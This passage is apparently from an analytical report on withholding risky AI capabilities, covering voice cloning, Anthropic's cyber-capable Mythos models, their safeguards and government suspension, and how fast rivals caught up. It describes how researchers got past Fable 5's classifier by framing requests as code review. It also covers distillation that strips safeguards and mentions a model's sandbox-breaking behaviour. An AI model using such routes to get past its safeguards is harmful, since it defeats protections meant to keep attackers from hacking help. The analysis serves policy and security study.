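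People could also download cloning software. James Betker published Tortoise, an open but slow model, in 2022. OpenAI lists him among the contributors to its newer audio models. In the autumn of 2023 the start-up Coqui released XTTS, which could imitate a voice in more than a dozen languages from a few seconds of audio. MyShell released OpenVoice around the start of 2024.

| Withheld model | Announced | Comparable hosted cloning | Comparable open weights |
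|---|---|---|---|
| VALL-E | January 2023 | January 2023 (ElevenLabs) | Autumn 2023 (XTTS), or earlier |
| Voicebox | June 2023 | Before the announcement | Autumn 2023 (XTTS), or earlier |
| Voice Engine's cloning function | March 2024 | Before the announcement | Before the announcement |

For Voice Engine, E was zero for both hosted access and open weights, so the limit min(D, E) was also zero, even though OpenAI had still not opened cloning to everyone two and a half years later. Withholding VALL-E might have protected the public for about nine months against people who needed to run the software themselves, but for only a few weeks against people willing to use ElevenLabs.

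These dates depend on what counts as comparable. Microsoft and OpenAI chose the recordings they published, so outsiders could not test VALL-E or Voice Engine against rivals under equal conditions. Voice Engine may well have sounded better than XTTS, but a fraudster doesn't need studio quality, and telephone lines remove much of the detail that would reveal a mediocre clone. By the time OpenAI announced its cloning function, an ElevenLabs clone had passed a bank's voice check, and the New Hampshire call had reached thousands of voters.

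The recording in that call was also made with ElevenLabs' software. A street magician made it for Steve Kramer, a political consultant, and later said that it had taken him less than 20 minutes and cost about a dollar. ElevenLabs traced the audio and suspended the account, but voters had already received the call. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone services, fined Kramer $6 million. He said he had wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI, and in June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges.

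Not all of the industry followed OpenAI in restricting voice cloning. By 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI was offering a product also called Custom Voices. Customers upload a clip of up to two minutes and can make 30 voices for free on xAI's website, but only companies with an enterprise contract can create them through the API. *Custom Voices*, the product's documentation, doesn't mention a consent recording, though the website may ask for one during upload.

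xAI's voice-cloning product is available only in the United States, excluding Illinois. xAI gives no reason for the exclusion, but Illinois has an unusually strict law on biometric data, which covers voiceprints and lets people sue companies that collect them without consent. If that law is the reason, it has done more to restrict xAI's voice cloning than OpenAI's example has.

OpenAI's decision may still have prevented some harm. Far more people use ChatGPT than specialised cloning services, and a free cloning button there would have tempted people who would never have looked for ElevenLabs. The limit min(D, E) reflects whether people can get an ability, but not how conveniently. Nobody has reported a fraud using Voice Engine's cloning function, but one was very unlikely with only about 10 vetted testers.

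### The four aims of the preview

OpenAI wanted the preview to encourage four changes. It listed them in March 2024 and repeated them that June:

- Banks and others should stop using voices to control access to accounts and sensitive information.
- Governments and companies should explore policies to protect people's voices.
- The public should learn what AI can do, including how it can deceive.
- Developers should speed up work on tracing where audio and video come from.

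These aims were sensible, and it is fairer to judge the preview by them than by the protection it gave, since OpenAI could not have expected it to give much.

The first aim was the most specific, and banks had not fully met it 16 months later. In July 2025, Sam Altman told a conference at the US Federal Reserve that he was terrified that some financial institutions apparently still accepted a voiceprint as proof of identity. He didn't say how many. Banks had reason to act before OpenAI's preview, since Cox had published his account of the Lloyds attack in February 2023, and they could have acted whether or not OpenAI withheld the model. The delay would have given them more time only if criminals had been waiting for Voice Engine.

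Regulators and lawmakers had started on the second aim before OpenAI announced the preview. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that existing limits on automated calls also cover calls that use AI-generated voices. Tennessee passed a law protecting people's voices from AI imitation in March, eight days before OpenAI's post. OpenAI's private demonstrations to policymakers may have contributed to measures like these, but the New Hampshire call and complaints from musicians are enough to explain them.

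Public education has a limit, because people cannot reliably tell a cloned voice from a real one. In a 2025 study by Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid, listeners took a clone and a real recording to be the same person about 80% of the time. They correctly recognised a cloned voice as artificial only about 60% of the time, where guessing would have scored 50%. A warning can still help if it teaches people to hang up and ring back on a number they know, which works even against a perfect clone.

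Reports of fraud suggest that many people have yet to learn this. In May 2025 the FBI warned that somebody had been impersonating senior American officials since April with text messages and AI-generated voice messages. That summer, an impostor used an imitation of Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice to contact three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. These cases show that criminals and impostors use cloned voices, whereas nobody had shown that GPT-2 was used for propaganda, but they don't show how common the practice is. Any total is unreliable because a victim who hears a relative's voice on a bad line often can't tell whether it was a clone, a recording or a good mimic.

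OpenAI made clear progress on the fourth aim. An update to its *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) states that supported audio from its newest voice models carries Google's SynthID watermark from 31 July 2026. Anyone can check a file with OpenAI's public verification tool. This helps a journalist who has time to examine a suspicious recording, but it does much less for a grandmother who gets a phone call from a cloned voice. Clones made with downloaded software may also have no watermark.

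OpenAI's consent checks have not become standard either. In March 2025, Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, tried to clone a voice from publicly available audio with six services. Four of them (ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo) had no effective technical safeguards and only asked users to tick a box confirming that they had the right to copy the voice. Descript and Resemble AI made cloning harder. Descript, for instance, required a recording of the speaker reading a consent statement. At least one company was therefore already running a commercial service that required spoken consent, which makes it harder for the others to argue that such a check is impractical.

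### Cutting off one function

OpenAI gave up only a small part of its business by restricting voice cloning, since it could still sell synthetic speech to every customer. It has kept the restriction for years, whereas it dropped DALL-E 2's waiting list after less than six months. The restriction mostly hurt people with good reasons to copy a voice. A patient who was losing her speech could not use Voice Engine unless her doctors were among the testers, though she could use a competitor's product.

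The method worked well for Voice Engine because cloning required an extra input, a recording, which OpenAI could refuse to accept from customers. Nobody could get around this by wording a request cleverly. The method would not have worked with open weights, since anyone who runs XTTS at home can give it any recording they like.

GPT-4o, which OpenAI announced in May 2024, was harder to restrict. It takes in and produces sound directly, and everyone who talks to it gives it a sample of their voice, so OpenAI could no longer refuse samples. DailyAI's *GPT-4o system card highlights weird voice assistant risks* describes rare cases in OpenAI's tests in which the model answered in an imitation of the user's voice without being asked.

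OpenAI instructed GPT-4o to use only preset voices and built a separate classifier to detect when its output strayed from them. The company acknowledged that unintended voice imitation remained a weakness. GPT-Live, the 2026 successor in ChatGPT, also launched with a fixed set of voices and safeguards against imitating real people, according to IT Brief UK. Developers who want to restrict hacking can't check output against a similar short list of what is approved, because much of the same work is ordinary programming.

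## Claude Mythos Preview: a model withheld for its cyber capability

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it would not sell to the public because the model was so good at hacking. Anthropic attributes this skill to the same abilities that make the model good at writing software. The company first gave the model to selected cyber defenders. Nine weeks later it released a public version that passed cybersecurity requests to a weaker model.

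### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets somebody make the program do something its owner doesn't want. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes one in the code that the Firefox web browser uses to lay out tables. The code stored a number in 16 bits of memory, which is enough to count to 65,535, and normally capped the number so that it would fit. A web page could get around the cap by combining an unusual setting with a table of more than 65,535 rows, which made the number overflow. Automated testing had missed this for years.

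An exploit is the code or data that turns such a mistake into an attack. Corrupting a number in memory often just crashes the program. An attacker has to control the corruption so that it changes something useful, then build on that change until they can run their own code. Even that may not be enough, because browsers run a website's code in a sandbox, a closed-off process with few permissions. The attacker then needs a second flaw to escape the sandbox, and sometimes more to take over the computer.

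Defenders look for the same software flaws as attackers, and in the same way. To convince a programmer that a flaw is real, a defender writes a test that triggers it, and that test is the beginning of an exploit. Their work differs only afterwards, when the defender writes a repair, called a patch, and the attacker breaks in. A model that refuses to look for flaws is therefore of little use to defenders. A patch can also help attackers for a while, because it shows where the flaw was, and anyone who hasn't installed it is still exposed.

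### The claims of 7 April

In its announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company claimed that Mythos Preview could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Over a few weeks it had found thousands of zero-days, flaws that the software's own developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic described three in detail:

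- A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it.
- A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which countless programs use to handle video, sat in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without noticing anything wrong.
- Several flaws in the Linux kernel, which the model had chained together by itself, let an ordinary user take complete control of the machine.

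The developers had patched all three before the announcement. For many of the others, Anthropic published only a hash, a short string of characters calculated from a text. Nobody can recover the text from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the details, readers can check them against the hash. A match shows that Anthropic had written the details down earlier, but not that the flaw was real or serious.

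### How the claims held up in outside tests

The first substantial check came from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested the model on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from looking around the network to taking it over. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

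Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had ever done so. It averaged 22 steps, which means that its seven failures averaged about 18. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. To see how reliable a model must be to get through such a long chain, suppose that every step is equally hard and independent of the rest. Finishing three times in ten then requires a success rate per step of

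$$0.3^{1/32}\approx 0.96.$$

At 0.93 reliability per step, the model would finish only about one attempt in ten. Real steps differ in difficulty, but the calculation shows how a small gain in reliability can turn occasional partial progress into complete attacks. With only ten attempts, the result is consistent with a true success rate for the full attack anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks on its own once somebody had given it access. But the simulated network had no defenders watching it, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't say whether it would succeed against a well-defended network. The model failed a second simulation, of an industrial control system, because it got stuck in the office part of the network. A later version of Mythos Preview solved that one too, in 3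 of 10 attempts, The Decoder reported.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, by Cheng, Lucas and colleagues for Anthropic (2026), describes two academic tests that appeared in the following weeks. ExploitBench, by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, uses 41 old flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs a website's programs. A model receives the flawed version and the patch and has to build an exploit, which a program checks for 16 separate abilities. Mythos Preview got as far as running its own code in 21 of the 41 cases. No other model did so with the same tools, though one did twice with a private set. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, but Lee and Brumley verified the results and transcripts.

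ExploitGym, from the University of California, Berkeley and other universities, covers 898 repaired flaws in many programs. With two hours per task and some of the usual protections switched off, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases, and Opus 4.6 did so in 15.

These results support Anthropic's claim about exploiting flaws more strongly than its claim about finding them, because in both benchmarks the model is given the flaw's location. Bruce Schneier, a security writer, wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that it is "just not true" that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models. Mozilla's experience partly supports his view, because its engineers had already found many unknown flaws with Opus 4.6, which anyone could use. But they also found that switching to Mythos Preview improved every stage of the work, including the search. Mythos Preview was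 probably better than other models at finding flaws, but its lead was much smaller than in exploiting them, the ability that had worried Anthropic most.

### Who got access, and on what terms

Project Glasswing was Anthropic's programme for using the model defensively. Its launch partners were four large technology companies (Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services), the chip and network equipment makers Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco, the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic later added about 150 more in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association.

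Partners could use the model to search their own software and open-source programs for flaws, and to test their defences by attacking them. In return, they were to share what they learned as far as they could. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Once these ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic also gave $4 million to organisations that support open-source security, and promised a public report within 90 days.

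Anthropic said it kept the model from everyone else because it did not yet have safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous answers. It planned to test new safeguards on a less capable Opus model first. It wanted eventually to offer models of this strength widely, and expected other developers to have them before long. The delay was meant to let defenders start earlier. Simon Willison, an independent programmer, found this persuasive, and accepted in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary* (2026) that the software industry needed time to prepare.

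Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move", and Anthropic did have something to gain from it. The partners included some of the largest possible customers for the model, and credits for its own service cost a company less than their face value. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised money in May at a valuation of $965 billion and then filed papers for a stock market listing. But Anthropic also gave up nine weeks of general sales of its best model. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic had never before published a model card (a technical description of a model, here 244 pages long) without also selling the model. The commercial motive is a reason to check Anthropic's claims about the model, and AISI's tests are better evidence about those claims than guesses about motives.

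### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Mozilla published the best record of repairs. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 security bugs that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means that normal use, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the bug. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in all of April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025 and 60 to 70 in February and March.

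The withheld model accounts for only part of this increase, which Mozilla attributes to better models and its own better methods for using them. By April it had built a system that ran many copies of a model at once, each searching one file, and discarded any suspected flaw the model couldn't reproduce. Engineers had developed the system with Opus 4.6 and swapped in Mythos Preview when they got access. More than 100 people contributed code to the repairs.

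The 271 bugs also didn't each give an attacker a way to take over a computer. Many of the most serious ones would work only in combination with others. Mozilla doesn't usually build exploits to test whether an attacker could use a bug, because it would rather spend the time fixing more bugs. Some of Firefox's earlier defences also worked well. According to the logs, the model repeatedly tried a kind of sandbox escape that Mozilla had blocked by redesigning part of the browser.

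Other partners mostly reported what they had found. By 22 May, they had together found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's progress report, which has the same title as the announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the web's traffic, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Anthropic did not give a total for how many of the flaws found by partners had been fixed, but it said one Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times the usual number of patches.

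Anthropic separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many maintained by volunteers. Openwall (2026), a security project, recorded the May figures from Anthropic's public dashboard. The later figures come from the same dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), which also includes flaws found by Anthropic's other models.

| Open-source flaws, running totals | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
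| Candidates that the models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed as real by people | 1,587 (only among those the model rated high or critical) | 6,009 |
| Reported to the projects | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

The number of reported flaws without a known patch rose from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. Over those months, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and the projects patched about three a day. Some of the reports are false alarms, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 to the projects without an outside check, sometimes at the maintainers' request. A patch in the table means only that the project has published a repair, which many users may not have installed.

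In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: it was early in the 90 days that developers customarily get before the finder of a flaw makes it public, some projects fix flaws without announcing it, and the maintainers were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

The first reason no longer explains much. By 2 November, more than 160 days had passed since the last of the flaws counted on 22 May was reported. Even if all 629 patches were for those 1,596 flaws, about six in ten would still have had no known patch. Anthropic's estimate that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average is probably too low, because it can hardly include the flaws that nobody has patched yet.

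### Doubts about the counts

The model found far more possible flaws than people could check, so the largest totals are partly its own estimates. By May, Anthropic and six outside security firms had assessed 1,752 of the open-source flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. About 91% were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model had rated them. In late summer, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of reported flaws in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). Among the flaws that both Claude and the project maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

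Garrity also questioned the reported share of flaws that were real. Anthropic had withdrawn 245 entries from the ledger, more than the 202 it listed as fixed. He pointed to curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, whose lead developer Daniel Stenberg had received five reports. Three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real vulnerability. Five reports are too few to overturn a rate based on thousands, and the two measures aren't directly comparable. The security firms judge whether a bug is real, and Anthropic counts it as valid even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainers won't fix it because it lies in code that an attacker can't normally reach. Anthropic now calls its count of valid flaws only one proxy for impact and says the number of patches is more reliable.

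The records were also inconsistent. When Garrity looked, the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws and the ledger showed 202. He suspected that Anthropic had produced the ledger partly with AI and hadn't reviewed it enough. He still considered tools like Claude very valuable for finding vulnerabilities.

Schneier's main complaint was that Anthropic withheld the details and asked people to trust it. Anthropic had already answered this in the progress report, saying it would follow the usual practice in computer security and give only examples and totals until most users had installed the patches. The details of a growing number of flaws, in programs such as OpenSSL, PostgreSQL and the Linux kernel, are now public. Nobody outside the project can yet check the tens of thousands of candidate flaws, so it is safer to judge the project by its patches.

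### Fable 5 for the public, Mythos 5 for defenders

On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to release such a model, but on 9 June it released one. Dianne Na Penn, an Anthropic product manager, told Fortune (2026) that the company was releasing it because it felt more confident in its safeguards. In the month before the launch Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on them by moving staff from other teams, and the US government, AISI and private companies had tested the safeguards. The work must have been well advanced when Anthropic made its statement in May.

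The public got Claude Fable 5, while Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. When Fable's safeguards classify a request as risky cybersecurity work, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead. Biology requests also go to Opus 4.8, although Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) and most other coverage focused on hacking. Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) put Fable's price at double that of Opus 4.8.

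Classifiers make that decision. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they block plainly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as looking for vulnerabilities. Anthropic also deliberately set them to block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A user who tricks the classifier a little usually gets through only the harmless requests in that margin. A wider margin blocks more honest programmers, and Anthropic made it wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

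Anthropic expected people to find jailbreaks, ways of wording a request to get past the safeguards. It hoped that most would each unlock only one narrow behaviour, and that a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, would take a lot of work to find. It also kept customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse.

### The suspension of 12 June

The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 three days after its public release. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. *Fable's Return and Fallout* attributes the order to the Department of Commerce. It was an export control that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone.

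The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, who had got around Fable's safeguards. According to Bove, officials feared that hostile actors could do the same. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order gave no details of the danger, and that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Defenders make that request every day, but an attacker could also use it to find flaws.

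Anthropic first described the result as a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. At the end of June it added that in one case Fable had also written code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. But Anthropic reported that every other model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If so, the bypass gave attackers nothing they didn't already have. This evidence comes from Anthropic, which badly wanted its product back. According to Anthropic, government researchers who tested the safeguards agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, but the government's own technical case against Fable is not on record in comparable detail.

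The quarrel also had a political background. Earlier in the year the Department of Defense had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the department use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Bove cites a Politico report that the administration had asked Anthropic to pull Fable voluntarily and that the company had resisted.

On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stopped harmless programming requests more often. The order, meant to keep a hacking tool from America's enemies, had also cut off Anthropic's foreign Glasswing partners, who were vetted defenders in allied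 countries. Anthropic was still negotiating to restore their access to Mythos 5 when Fable returned worldwide.

Anthropic agreed to give the government earlier access to its most capable models so that officials could test them before release. It also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale measures how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Going by Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the jailbreak described there would score very low on the first measure. The company said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process with clear rules.

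### Wider access from August to November

Anthropic began to loosen the restriction in August. On the 21st, it announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that Mythos 5 was available in Claude Security, which scans a company's code for flaws and suggests repairs. The company also set up a $35 million fund for open-source security. Someone who can reach the model only through a scanner has less opportunity to ask it for a complete attack, although a list of flaws in widely used code is also valuable to an attacker.

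Versions 5.1 of both models followed in September. On 6 October, Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, through which security professionals can apply for models with fewer blocks. The programme now has three levels of access, and Glasswing members moved to the one called Specialized Access. Anthropic thus went from vetting a few dozen large organisations by invitation to running a standing procedure through which others could apply.

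Version 5.2 came out on 9 November. It keeps the division between a guarded model for everyone and a less guarded one for verified organisations, which now also include biomedical researchers (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The price fell to $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of what Anthropic had set for Mythos Preview. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* reports that companies with a Claude Enterprise contract can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security without joining the verification programme.

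Fable 5.2 also blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic maintains that the safeguards are just as robust. This is possible because most blocked requests come from honest users, and a better classifier can allow many of those requests without helping an attacker. But a more lenient classifier would also block fewer requests, so the drop doesn't prove Anthropic's claim. Fable still blocks requests for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission) and for writing exploits.

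Anthropic is also trying to stop other developers from using the model's answers to copy it. This practice, known as distillation, can reproduce a model's abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic says the techniques in Fable 5.2 cut the data these developers collect by 90% to 99%.

### What the head start was worth

Nobody has identified an attack that the restriction prevented. It did keep a dangerous capability from people who could not have built it, since AISI's tests and the benchmark results confirmed that Mythos Preview could do things that publicly available models couldn't. The delay in access to its full hacking ability was also much longer than the nine weeks between Mythos Preview and Fable 5. Seven months after the announcement, most people still could not get that ability from Anthropic, though they may have been able to get it elsewhere for part of that time. In May, Cheng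 and colleagues expected models this strong to be widely available within 6 to 12 months.

The time also produced useful evidence and procedures. Outsiders measured the model's abilities before the public could use it, and Anthropic built and tested safeguards it admitted it had lacked. Critics such as Garrity could count the repairs themselves on Anthropic's dashboard, although it had inconsistencies. The suspension set a less encouraging precedent, because a government overrode the developer's judgement within three days, gave few reasons, and cut off defenders along with everyone else.

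The delay most helped defenders who control their own code and have the staff to repair it. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April, Mozilla could still have found the same 271 bugs, but attackers could have searched Firefox with the same tool while more than 100 people were still writing patches. Mozilla finished those repairs before Fable 5 came out. The repairs will keep protecting Firefox users who install the updates, however many similar models appear. In November, Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead said that each round of work with a new Claude model had left fewer and subtler bugs to find, though Mythos 5.2 still found about twice as many as its predecessor.

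The head start was too short for open-source projects that depend on volunteers, and more time alone wouldn't have solved the problem. In the three weeks after Claude Security's launch, companies used Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own code. By 22 May, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had reported to them. They needed people to check reports and write fixes more than they needed a stronger model. Yet Anthropic's April plan set aside up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview and $4 million in donations to open-source organisations. The $35 million fund came in August, more than four months after the announcement and ten weeks after Fable 5 first reached the public.

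## How soon other models matched Mythos Preview

OpenAI released a model with similar hacking ability 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Ordinary users got it with strict safeguards, so attackers who couldn't bypass them had to wait for a comparable model they could download. The Chinese developer Z.ai published GLM-5.3, a downloadable model that comes close, at the end of August 2026, nearly five months after Anthropic's announcement.

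| What outsiders could do | Model | Date in 2026 | Time since 7 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a comparable model through a hosted service with safeguards | GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 16 days |
| Download a model that can complete AISI's simulated network attack | Kimi K3 | About the end of July | Nearly 4 months |
| Download a model about as successful at exploiting known flaws in Chrome | GLM-5.3 | End of August | Nearly 5 months |

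OpenAI must have finished training GPT-5.5 some time before releasing it, so the company may already have had a comparable model when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

### GPT-5.5 on the same tests

Anthropic had expected a longer lead. In April, it estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

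AISI published its first results for GPT-5.5 on 30 April. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time on expert-level tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. According to The Decoder, this gap was within the margin of error, whereas GPT-5.4 had scored only 52.4%. GPT-5.5 also completed "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, in two of ten attempts, compared with three for Mythos Preview.

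AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* updated both figures in May. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in three of ten attempts, and a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in six. GPT-5.5 had roughly matched the version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested in April, but Anthropic had since improved its model.

Ten attempts per model are too few to show that six successes reflect more skill than three. Suppose the models were equally good, and chance alone decided how the nine successes fell among the 20 attempts. The probability of a split at least as uneven as six to three is then

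$$2\sum_{k=0}^{3}\frac{\binom{10}{k}\binom{10}{9-k}}{\binom{20}{9}}\approx 0.37.$$

Two equal models would produce such a gap more than a third of the time.

AISI's shorter tasks could not distinguish between the models either, because they had become too easy. Only six would take a human expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, with a cap on how much text it could process. GPT-5.5 solved five every time under the same cap, and the sixth every time without the cap.

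### What finishing the simulated attack proves

The attack in "The Last Ones" crosses a network of about 20 computers divided into four sections. According to TechInformed, the model first explores the network and breaks into a web application. It then steals passwords, moves from machine to machine, takes apart unfamiliar programs, corrupts the system the company uses to build its software, and copies out protected data. The later steps take longer and need more specialised knowledge, so a model that reaches step 16 has done much less than half the work.

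This test measures whether a model can carry out a long plan without losing track, which is a large part of real hacking. It is a much weaker measure of the ability to find unknown flaws in well-tested software. The experts who built the network put weaknesses in it and left a route from one end to the other, so the model has something to find if it keeps looking. Someone searching OpenBSD for flaws doesn't know whether there are any left to find.

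AISI later built a harder simulation, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model newer than GPT-5.5, failed every attempt, while the two Astra models succeeded in every run they completed.

Matching Mythos Preview on the network simulation, "The Last Ones", also doesn't establish that a model is as good at building exploits, the ability that had worried Anthropic most. By May, no other model had matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, the set of flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. I would therefore call GPT-5.5 comparable at attacking weakly defended networks, but not yet shown to be equal at finding and exploiting new flaws.

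### Which of GPT-5.5's abilities the public got

Users of the public GPT-5.5 could use it for ordinary programming, including much of the debugging that also makes software safer. Axios reported that OpenAI put strict safeguards on hacking requests and reserved less restricted versions for vetted defenders in its Trusted Access programme. AISI's scores measure what the model can do, which may be more than the safeguards would let an ordinary subscriber use for an attack.

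E was therefore 16 days for someone who could defeat OpenAI's safeguards. Other users couldn't get the feared function from GPT-5.5, or from Fable 5 when Anthropic released it in June.

Defenders gained more from the second model. The White House had reportedly urged Anthropic not to give more organisations access to Mythos Preview, while OpenAI was helping federal agencies, state and local governments and allied countries sign up for its own programme. In June OpenAI made GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more capable and more permissive version. It beat even Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Defenders whom Anthropic had turned away could now apply to OpenAI, while attackers without a convincing identity still had to get past safeguards. In Commey's terms, this substitute reached some defenders before most attackers, as a developer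 would want.

### The usual lag of open-weight models

An attacker can use a downloaded model without anyone's approval, so the date when comparable weights became public matters more. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated how long this usually takes. AISI matched open-weight models with earlier closed models that had similar scores and counted the months between their release dates.

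It tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek. In one part, each model had five attempts at each of 70 tasks, which ranged from ones a data analyst might manage to eight meant for experts with ten or more years of experience. The other part used the simulated networks, with ten attempts on "The Last Ones".

| Open-weight model | Closest closed model on the separate tasks | Result on "The Last Ones" |
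|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released 4 months earlier | Got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

AISI concluded from these results that open-weight models trailed by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 separately and also judged its cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which supports the four-month figure. The seven-month figure understates DeepSeek's lag, because its model did worse on the simulated network than one that was already seven months old and had not been the best of its time.

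AISI considered the network results weaker evidence than the separate tasks, because it had few networks to test on. It also couldn't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it was bad at following a long plan. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so a determined attacker might do somewhat better with them.

The lag is less protective than it looks because the trailing models are cheaper to run. AISI estimates that one full attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus attempt, someone could run V4-Pro 71 times. The extra attempts would help if the model failed at random, but not if it got stuck at the same step every time.

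### Projecting the lag from April

If open-weight models had kept the same lag, one would have matched Mythos Preview between 7 August and 7 November 2026. The older lag of six to ten months would have put the date between October 2026 and February 2027.

AISI warned against assuming that open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. Before that jump, it had estimated that the length of cyber tasks the best models could complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months. Suppose a new model can handle tasks $J$ times as long as this trend predicted, and open models continue to improve at the old rate. They then need an additional

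$$4.7\log_2 J\ \text{months}$$

to catch up. If Mythos Preview was twice as far along as expected, the window moves back by 4.7 months, to between late December 2026 and late March 2027. Nobody knows the right value of $J$, since AISI's tasks were too easy to measure it. But the calculation explains why the simple projection was optimistic about open models, or pessimistic if one is worried about attackers.

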